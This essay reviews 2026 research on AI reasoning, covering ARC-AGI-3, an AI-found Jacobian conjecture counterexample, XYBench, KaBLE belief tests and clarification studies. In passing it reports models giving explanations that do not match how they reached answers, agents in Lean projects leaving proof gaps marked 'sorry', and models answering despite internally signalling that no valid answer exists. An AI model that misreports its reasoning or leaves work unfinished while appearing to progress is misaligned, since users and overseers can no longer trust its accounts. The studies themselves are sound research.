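The quickest reversal came on ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to resist memorisation. Its tests began as coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaced these with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

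In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra's two scores came from the same model, so the gap of about 30 points was due to the setup. Someone who saw only the lower score might have attributed all the missing points to the model.

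These results refute the prediction that language models can't learn unfamiliar games, but they don't show which rules a model inferred while winning.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell has argued for years that a score cannot show how a system reached its answers. In The Yale Review she gives the example of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often put one next to the malignant lesions. She also warns that models may have memorised benchmark questions. GPT-4, for example, did far better on programming problems published before its training ended than on later ones. She adds that a single accuracy figure does not show whether a system would still do well if the questions changed slightly. Finally, she objects to giving models tests designed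 for people, such as the bar exam, because their designers assumed that nobody taking them had memorised large parts of the internet.

Her remedy comes from psychologists who study babies and animals, which can't explain themselves either. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with her, describes Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. He was in fact watching his questioners, who tensed and relaxed without realising it, and he failed when they did not know the answer. More correct answers would not have revealed this. The experimenter had to vary whether the questioner knew the answer, which would have made no difference to a horse that could do arithmetic.

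In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles, each built around a concept such as inside and outside or above and below. They asked o3 and other models for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the grids came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often than people's on shortcuts that fit the examples, and less often expressed the concept the puzzle was about. With images, accuracy fell sharply, though models often stated the right rule and then applied it badly. Judged by accuracy alone, the models looked better than their rules with text and worse with images.

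*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in syllogisms, arguments such as "all dogs are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all dogs are animals". When long strings of random symbols replaced the nouns, GPT-5 judged every argument correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 25 of them.

A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Claude described carrying the 1 in an addition that it had actually done another way. Neither a right nor a wrong explanation therefore proves what reasoning a model used. A better check in ConceptARC would be to build new puzzles on which the stated shortcut and the intended concept give different answers, and see which answer the model gives.

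### What follows when a failure disappears

A model that once miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and now gets it right may have learned to spell words out and count. But the question was so famous that the answer probably appeared often in the training text, and developers had good reason to train models on it. Counting letters is also a poor test of concepts. Models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, so the earlier failure was mostly due to the form of the input.

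Other failures also disappear for various reasons. A model can stop inventing citations because it has learned which works exist, because it looks them up, or because it has learned to answer "I don't know." Gemini did better on reversals by guessing and checking. Any of these changes makes the model more useful, but only some improve its understanding of the subject.

The amount of reasoning matters too. In *A2RBench* (2026), a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5 solved 38% of 108 puzzles, while the newer GPT-5.4 solved 23% and GPT-5.2 solved 18%. GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens as either. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored differently despite using almost the same number of tokens, so the length of the reasoning can't explain everything, and the researchers also point to differences in strategy. If less reasoning can lower a model's score by a third or more, a failure may show only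 that the model stopped reasoning too soon.

Failures are still informative when the obvious alternative explanations have been ruled out. The reversal experiment was good evidence because the facts were new, the question was easy and the model could answer it when the relevant sentence was in its prompt. The problem therefore lay with stored facts rather than with the model's understanding of identity. A failure's disappearance would be just as informative if researchers retested the findings that no longer hold, using versions of the tests that no developer could have prepared for. For example, a model that has learned to count letters should be able to count them in made-up words and Welsh village names as well as in "strawberry".

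## The Jacobian counterexample and the question of new ideas

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model can do more than repeat what it has read, because its training data can't contain the answers. In 2026 models began to solve famous ones. In July a model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, with a counterexample short enough to check by hand. Mathematicians disagree about how much of an idea the counterexample contains.

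### What the conjecture claimed

Take a rule that moves every point of the plane:

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\; y)$$

The rule $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2, y)$ slides each point to the right by the square of its height, so (1, 2) goes to (5, 2). The rule $(x, y) \mapsto (x - y^2, y)$ slides every point back. Both rules are polynomial maps, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks area close to a given point. It comes from the rates at which each output changes with each input:

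$$\det \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 \cdot 1 - 2y \cdot 0 = 1$$

Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, so points very close together land in different places. Points far apart might still land in the same place. On a spiral staircase seen from above, neighbouring steps cover different spots, but steps one full turn apart cover the same spot.

The conjecture said that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it, in any number of dimensions. Such a map could therefore never behave like the staircase. The mathematician Melissa Lee recounts the history in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general one in 1939. Several well-known mathematicians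 published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. In two dimensions, computations confirmed the conjecture for polynomials up to degree 100.

### A counterexample in one post

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional map on X. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

$$\begin{aligned} &(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

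The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check the three points with school arithmetic. For example, the last output at the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but is routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Others did the same within a day using Lean, a similar program. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

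Terence Tao explained on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), why brute force would be unlikely to find such a map. It has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. For the determinant to be constant, every other coefficient has to vanish, which gives

$$\binom{21}{3} - 1 = 1329$$

conditions. (The post has 1,299, apparently a slip.) A degree-seven polynomial in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, and a map made of three such polynomials has 360. Somebody who picked coefficients at random would have practically no chance.

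### The reason it works

The example looks less surprising once one knows that it comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which of the three terms is kept separate, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same product. Multiplication can still be reversed locally, near any pair whose factors have no root in common. For example, after a small change to the pair (t − 1) and (t − 2)(t − 3), the root of the product near 1 still belongs to the linear factor.

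The remaining step is to reduce the construction to three dimensions. A linear polynomial has two coefficients and a quadratic has three, so the pairs form a five-dimensional space. One condition rules out shared roots and also prevents rescaling, such as doubling one factor and halving the other. A second condition fixes a combination of the cubic's coefficients. There are essentially three ways to choose that combination, and only one makes the remaining set of pairs equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified this by calculation but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

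Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation of the example and posted it the day after Alpöge's announcement, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). So AI helped find both the example and an explanation of it.

### What the people did and what the model did

Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the conjecture, and Fable "for working during the world cup final". There is little else on record. Lee noted in July that neither the prompts nor the model's output was public. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in September in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example. Outsiders can't tell whether Alpöge told Fable where to look, or how many attempts failed first. Alpöge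 was also an unusually experienced user, having spent a decade on computational problems of this kind, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), a follow-up, records more clearly what the person and the models each contributed. Mathematicians had already connected this conjecture with the Jacobian one. The paper's author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false, which was a very good hint, and asked whether the Gaussian moments conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model produced one in four variables with no further help. After seeing that example, Claude Fable 5 found another in three variables.

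### Points in the plane and logic puzzles

Two other results of 2026 are harder to attribute to a lucky formula. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid the number of such pairs grows barely faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found one that does. The Decoder reports that Will Sawin of Princeton puts the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which compounds without limit.

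The second result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n letters there are $2^n$ choices, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time any method needs must grow at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Nobody has said as much about the model's part in the Jacobian example.

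### Whether a model needs ideas to do this

The argument that it does starts from how rare success is. A system that knew only which symbols tend to follow which could write endless formulas that look like polynomial maps, but practically all of them would fail as counterexamples. The 3-SAT result is stronger evidence because its algorithm has to work on every possible puzzle, which only a general argument can establish. Each notion in such an argument has to keep the same meaning throughout, a kind of consistency GPT-4o could not manage over four lines of verse.

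The reply is that mathematical results can be checked exactly, which is mostly not true of forecasts or judgments about research. A system can be wrong nearly all the time, discard its failures and still produce a correct result, which is all the public sees. Lee thinks the hard part of the Jacobian example was finding a good way to search an enormous space of possible maps. The Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, says the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", too many for people to check on their own.

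Tao's count doesn't settle this, because it applies to a search through all maps of that degree. Alpöge's map has a symmetry. If you halve x, double y and quadruple z, the three outputs are multiplied by 4, 2 and 1/2. A search restricted to degree-seven maps with this symmetry has 26 coefficients to choose and 36 conditions to meet, instead of 360 and 1,329. A computer might well complete that search, but someone has to decide to restrict it this way. Imposing a symmetry is a standard technique, and a model that chose the right one would be using a mathematical idea, though an old one. It is not public whether Fable or Alpöge did this, or whether the example came from somewhere else.

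Wide search is also a less natural explanation of the unit distance proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by mathematicians who worked through the proof, says the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and people only helped improve the exposition afterwards. However, a model can try and discard many approaches in its reasoning before it answers.

### Old ingredients and new results

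The same mathematicians say the proof relies crucially on ideas that they trace, at least in retrospect, to earlier number theorists. Trying to build a counterexample from number fields, which are number systems made by adding numbers such as √2 to the ordinary fractions, was not entirely new either. But it is subtle, and perhaps most experts believed Erdős's conjecture and so had little reason to pursue the approach. Asked whether the proof taught mathematicians something, Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" in Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Model Yields Polynomial Gain on Unit Distance Pairs*, because number theory turned out to be much more relevant to such questions than they had suspected. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found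 exciting in itself. By this account the model combined known ideas in a way that nobody had made work, as mathematicians often do.

Opinions of the Jacobian example are less enthusiastic. Mathew told Roytburg that with current models you get the "how" without the "why". Anyone can confirm that the example works, but he would have liked a story to go with it. Blumberg compares it to Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that says cancer can be cured. People wanted the conjecture settled because they expected to learn something in the process.

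These are fair complaints about a formula in a social media post, but they soon became outdated. Besides the explanation by multiplying polynomials, van den Essen found a way to reach a counterexample using only elementary mathematics and no AI. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended the construction so that as many points as one likes can map to the same point. Gao says that the main idea was his own and that Fable helped with the proofs and the writing. Mathematicians have learned something from the example, even if much of the explanation came later.

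Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets a different test. He says that understanding a result means being able to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate it from the idea. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Fable on this example. He also thinks that understanding fundamentally means knowing what to ask, and that machines are "abysmal" at this because their questions are either boring or obviously true or false. The results of 2026 are consistent with his view, since people had posed all three of these problems long before. In July he also doubted that models could yet write a delicate 150-page proof. In September OpenAI announced that its own model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*.

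### Ten billion billion curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows that progress can be slow without a new idea, even when results are easy to check. Elliptic curves are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and number theorists want to know which solutions are fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate an infinite supply of the others. High ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 only in 2024.

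In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, reached rank 30 and then 31 within days, using an internal version of Claude and, according to Bischoff, a relatively simple prompt. Progress then slowed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 19 November that people using AI had searched roughly $10^{19}$ curves and found three of rank at least 32. All the new records use Elkies's 2006 technique of slicing a particular surface to get promising curves. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told the magazine that AI is now a real participant in the search, but that two decades ago a human constructed the geometric object behind the records.

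The main question is whether ranks have an upper limit, and more records won't answer it. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney thinks answering it needs "some kind of genuine new idea". Her collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week after August, as an advertisement for some unpublished method. When none appeared, he concluded that nobody has such a method. AI had not produced the new idea by November, but people haven't either, and they have had far longer. The search did advance a little, as Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's.

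### The word "sorry"

All these problems came with a clear target. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied what agents do when they have to choose the target themselves. They used more than 6,000 saved steps from nine projects in which people had translated mathematics into Lean, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem. At each step, they gave an agent the project as it then stood, hid everything that came later, and asked it to take the next step. They then compared its changes with the ones people had made.

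Lean has a keyword, "sorry", which lets someone leave a gap in a proof and carry on elsewhere. All three agents had a strong tendency to use it.

| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed items that contained a "sorry" | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Changed items unconnected to any other change in the same step | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
| Typical size of a change, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
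| Items deleted over all steps | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

An item is a definition, a lemma (a minor result used to prove others) or a theorem. People worked near a gap more often than in it, most often two steps away in the chain of results. They preferred longer items and were more willing than the agents to work in the densely connected middle of a proof, where its main ideas tend to be. The agents worked more at the edges, close to the basic definitions or the final theorem. They avoided goals stated in unusual ways, but they sought out unusually written proofs and made them more conventional.

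Gyevnár and DeDeo write, "perhaps uncharitably", that the agents retain much of the character of older autocomplete systems. The comparison is a little unfair, because a "sorry" does mark something missing, a project is not finished until every "sorry" is gone, and the prompt gave the agents no other guidance. Even Claude filled only about a tenth of the gaps available to it, so the agents were not just reacting to a word.

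The agents missed why the gaps were there. People leave a "sorry" because a proof is tedious, because it depends on work that isn't done yet, or because they suspect the statement is wrong. Depending on the agent, between 25% and 48% of the gaps it chose to work on belonged to statements that people later changed, so much of that effort was premature. A proof checker would not have detected this problem, because it can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the statement was worth proving.

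## Requests that rest on a mistaken assumption

A user can also try to fix the wrong problem. Suppose the frosting keeps sliding off someone's cupcakes and they ask a model how to thicken it. The model suggests cornflour, which does thicken frosting, but the cakes are still warm, so the frosting will probably keep sliding. The example comes from *XYBench*, a benchmark of 8,115 such questions. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, built it with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins University and released it in November 2026.

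Programmers call this an XY problem. A person wants X, wrongly believes that Y will achieve it, and asks only about Y, so the stated request differs from the intended one. LLM-Coding's *XY Problem* traces the term to online help forums of the early 2000s and cites the advice to "describe the goal, not the step" from Raymond's 2001 guide *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*.

In a typical programming case, someone asks for a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) to extract data from an XML file. XML marks up text with nested tags, and regular expressions tend to fail on these, so a parser, a program made for reading such files, would work better.

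These mistakes are harder to spot than the impossible number in the deck with 543 club cards, because nothing in the frosting question is false. According to PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a Korean summary of the research paper, earlier benchmarks mostly dealt with false beliefs about facts, whereas XYBench deals with mistaken ideas about how to do something. Checking whether each sentence of the question is true won't reveal those ideas. In 42.8% of the Stack Overflow questions, the person had fixed on an unsuitable approach from the start, and in another 31.5% they didn't know about a concept they needed.

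### Where the questions and the goals came from

| Source | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,557 | Real programming questions where an answer or comment mentions an "XY problem" |
| Stack Exchange | 184 | Real questions from 17 related sites, on subjects such as electronics and Linux |
| Chosen by hand | 102 | Questions about cooking, sewing, home repair and the like, from forums, Reddit and conversations at work |
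| WikiHow | 6,272 | Questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from about 2,500 how-to guides |

Ai2 describes all of these as real-world questions, but a model wrote 77% of them.

The researchers couldn't ask the forum posters what they had really wanted, so they inferred it from the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each question with its three highest-scored answers and the accepted answer, and extracted the stated and intended requests. The researchers also reworded the questions slightly, in case models had memorised them. GPT-5 then judged whether answering the stated request or the intended one would help the person more, and the researchers dropped the questions for which a literal answer was enough.

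For the WikiHow questions, Sonnet 4.5 first picked a step that beginners often get wrong, with serious consequences, and then wrote a question that someone making that mistake might ask. The researchers removed hints that revealed the goal and added details that made the stated request sound natural, such as not wanting to waste expensive icing sugar.

People then checked five details for each question in a sample of the results. According to PyTorchKR, all five were right for 84.0% of the Stack Overflow questions but only 68.5% of the WikiHow ones. The Stack Overflow results therefore deserve more trust, and they can also be compared with human answers, which the WikiHow questions don't have.

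### Mentioning the fix and concentrating on it

XYBench checks whether an answer contains a solution to the stated request and, separately, to the intended one. It also measures which of the two requests the answer emphasises, or whether it balances them. Finally, it checks whether the answer identifies the misconception, by steering the person towards the goal and discouraging or avoiding the mistaken approach.

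Suppose someone's vacuum cleaner has lost suction because the hose is clogged, and they ask which more powerful model to buy. An answer might spend several paragraphs on powerful vacuum cleaners and suggest checking the hose only at the end. It would contain a solution to the real problem but still emphasize the stated request.

Ai2 tested five models, with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. On Stack Overflow, 71% of GPT-5's answers mentioned a fix for the real goal, compared with 67% of the top human answers. The figure was 66% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 64% for Qwen3.5-9B, 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But only 41% of GPT-5's answers focused on the goal, compared with 55% for people, and the other four models scored between 35% and 41%. Answers from all five models focused on the stated request more often than on the goal.

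If every answer that focuses on the goal also contains a fix, then people who mentioned a fix made it their main point 82% of the time (55/67), compared with 58% for GPT-5 (41/71). So GPT-5's answers differ from good human answers mainly in how often they make a fix the main point once they mention one.

Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, mentioned the right fix more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Qwen should have come last if the difficulty were mainly a lack of knowledge.

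Two further experiments in the paper, which PyTorchKR describes, support this reading. Given two answers to choose from, models picked the one focused on the goal 71–84% of the time. The researchers conclude that models can recognise the better answer but don't write it. This conclusion is a little generous, because choosing is easier than writing when one answer already points out that the cakes are warm. For GPT-5 the result is also partly circular, since the researchers used GPT-5's preferences to decide which questions to keep.

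The other experiment added a line to the question asking the model to correct any misconception. Models then identified 10 to 22 percentage points more of the misconceptions on Stack Overflow, so they could evidently detect more mistakes than they had been pointing out. But the emphasis of their answers hardly changed, and even after pointing out mistakes, they did not reorganise the answers around the goal.

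Post-training may be the cause, since it rewards models for doing what users ask, but XYBench doesn't test this. There is evidence of a similar split inside models. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examined questions with no valid answer, including some in mathematics and programming. The models' internal activity contained a usable signal that no answer was possible, but they answered anyway. Strengthening or weakening that signal made the models more or less likely to acknowledge the problem, while random changes did not. The signal was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, so it did not trigger a refusal. The frosting question does have an answer, however, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens there.

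### How far to trust the comparison

The most interesting result, the gap between people and models in emphasis, depends on the least reliable measure. Two people checked the judge's verdicts on 500 of the models' answers. They agreed with it at least 97.5% of the time on whether a solution was present and 84.6–93.3% of the time on misconceptions, but only 74.2–79.8% of the time on emphasis. Random errors would tend to make people and models look more alike, so they probably don't explain the gap. A consistent bias could, for instance if the judge treated long answers with many suggestions differently from short ones. The check didn't cover human answers, so the judge's accuracy on those is unknown.

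The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers derived each goal partly from the top answers on the site and then scored a top answer against it. Voters had already picked that answer over the others, so an ordinary reply would presumably do worse. Even so, the top answers concentrated on the goal only 55% of the time. Either the researchers sometimes got the goal wrong, or a good answer can spend much of its length on the question as asked.

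Some people do want the literal answer. A programmer with one small XML file whose layout never changes may be right to use a regular expression, and a student with homework about regular expressions has to use one. The researchers removed questions for which a literal answer was enough, so XYBench can't show how often a model second-guesses someone who knows what they are doing, and a model that told every user they were asking the wrong question could score fairly well.

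How much a model should redirect people depends on the stakes. Sambara, Pu and colleagues say in *MedRedFlag*, their paper on health questions from real patients, that safe medical communication usually means addressing the false assumption and then the patient's actual situation, instead of answering the original question. A more literal answer is acceptable when someone needs help with a regular expression and has a backup of their file.

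Each model also had to answer a single message, whereas in a real conversation it could have asked what the person was trying to do. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Claude Fable, which might do better. Newer models may not fix this quickly, though. In Queen and Zou's retest of fifty findings, the findings that still held were mostly about what models favour, and how much of an answer a model devotes to the user's plan looks more like a preference than an inability.

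A test of agents avoids the problem of judging emphasis, because an agent either completes its task or doesn't. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers added plausible but wrong user suggestions to Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. The drop shows that an agent can fail a whole task by going along with a bad plan, but it doesn't measure how often real users mislead agents, because the researchers planted the advice.

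### Telling users what they believe

The person with the sliding frosting never mentions the belief that causes the trouble. Models also have trouble with false beliefs that users state outright, which ought to be easier to deal with. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with very simple questions. A user says they believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is yes, regardless of the medical evidence.

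The KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) benchmark uses 1,000 statements, half true and half false. Each appears in 13 kinds of question, for a total of 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the statement is true, some whether the user believes it, and some whether another person does. Others are about knowledge, which differs from belief because a person can believe something false but can't know it.

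When a belief was true, the first 15 models tested acknowledged that the person held it 92.1% of the time. When it was false, they did so 54.4% of the time if the belief was the user's and 80.7% of the time if it was someone else's. The study published in November 2025 extended the test to 24 models, according to Stanford (2025). Nature Asia (2025) reports that models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) acknowledged users' false beliefs an average of 38.6% less often than their true ones. Models tended to correct users instead of acknowledging that they held the false belief.

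When the belief was Mary's and not the user's, those older models were 15.5% less accurate if it was false than if it was true, but newer ones were only 1.6% less accurate. The newer models can evidently represent someone as believing a falsehood, since a model without the concept of a false belief should have as much trouble with Mary's as with the user's.

The results also show that models don't simply defer to users. On XYBench they accepted mistaken plans, while on KaBLE they corrected people who hadn't asked to be corrected. One difference is that KaBLE gives the model an explicit false statement.

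### Checking the fact instead of the belief

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause by testing ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They reworded KaBLE's questions about the user's own beliefs in 18 ways, so that a user might suppose, vaguely remember or seriously doubt something. The question always repeated the user's words, and the right answer was always yes.

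With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when the statement was false. One would expect this pattern from a model that checks the facts, since it is sensible to doubt something false.

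The five largest models usually did well with users who were 0% to 80% confident. When the user was 100% confident of something false, the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points. Complete confidence should be the easiest case for anyone who grasps what a belief is, so these models did not apply the concept consistently.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were answering a different question. In about 43% of a sample of responses, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. Those responses were right about false beliefs only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade it. The table shows how often the ten models gave the right answer when the statement was false.

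| The user's words | No instruction | Checking required | Checking allowed | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

A one-sentence instruction recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the models had more ability than they had been using. How much more is uncertain, because the right answer was always yes, and an instruction that only made the models more likely to say yes would also have raised their scores. Questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", would help to settle this, but Nguyen and Salim leave them to future work.

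Another experiment did guard against this problem, by reducing how much attention a model paid to the disputed statement while answering. Llama 3.1 8B then correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief 71% of the time, up from 59%. It had not simply started saying yes to everything, because when asked whether the same false statements were true, it was still right 80% of the time, down from 83%. The method had smaller, mixed or no effects on the other nine models. None of the ten was a leading commercial model, and all the tests were single exchanges from one benchmark.

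Forbidding models to fact-check would be a poor general remedy. It might suit a program that takes notes on what people say, but a patient with a false belief about a medicine needs to hear that it is false. KaBLE's format makes acknowledging a belief and correcting it look more opposed than they are, because a model must answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". In a conversation, a model can confirm that someone believes knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and also tell them they needn't worry about it.

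## Requests that leave something unsaid

A request can be free of mistakes and still be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the model needs to carry it out as the user wishes. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book dinner for four on Friday but doesn't give a time. They assume the assistant won't pay a £200 deposit without checking. They have always liked the steakhouse, but last week they mentioned that their daughter, who is coming, has given up meat. If the assistant gets the booking wrong, it may have failed to infer what the user wanted, inferred it without acting on it, or lost track of it during the task.

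### Spotting an ambiguous question and asking about it

"Who played Annie?" has at least three right answers, because different actresses took the role in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from a dataset, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 clear. There were three settings. In the first, the models answered the questions. In the second, they had to say whether each question was ambiguous. In the third, GPT-5 nano classified the models' ordinary responses as answers, refusals or requests for clarification.

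| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 61% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
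| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 63% | 0.3% |

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models spotted 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

The "knowing" in their title overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, though. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Even GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best, were only about 24 percentage points more likely to call a question ambiguous when it was ambiguous than when it was clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more than any other model, but slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.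 Several of these models fail to ask in large part because they don't recognise the ambiguity.

A direct answer can also be a good one. A reply that named all three Annies would count as a direct answer under the instructions Su and Cardie gave GPT-5 nano, and most users would prefer it to a question.

When the researchers added Wikipedia passages to each question, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but models became less likely to ask for clarification. Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell by half, to 2.4%. GPT-4o recognised 62% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question can be answered. For example, a passage about the 1982 film answers "Who played Annie?", but the user may have a different film in mind.

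They blame post-training for the models' failure to ask for clarification. Human raters reward answers that seem helpful, and if answers that admit uncertainty get lower ratings, a model learns not to admit it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with different rewards. The newest of the ten models came out in April 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current assistants ask.

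### Finding out what a plan depends on

More recent models do ask questions, at least when told to, but they often fail to get the information they need. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built from 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. In one task, an agent plans a morning of door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Its records list vehicle 1 as available until 11:40. The operator, who stands in for the person making the request, knows that the vehicle has to be back by 10:00 today.

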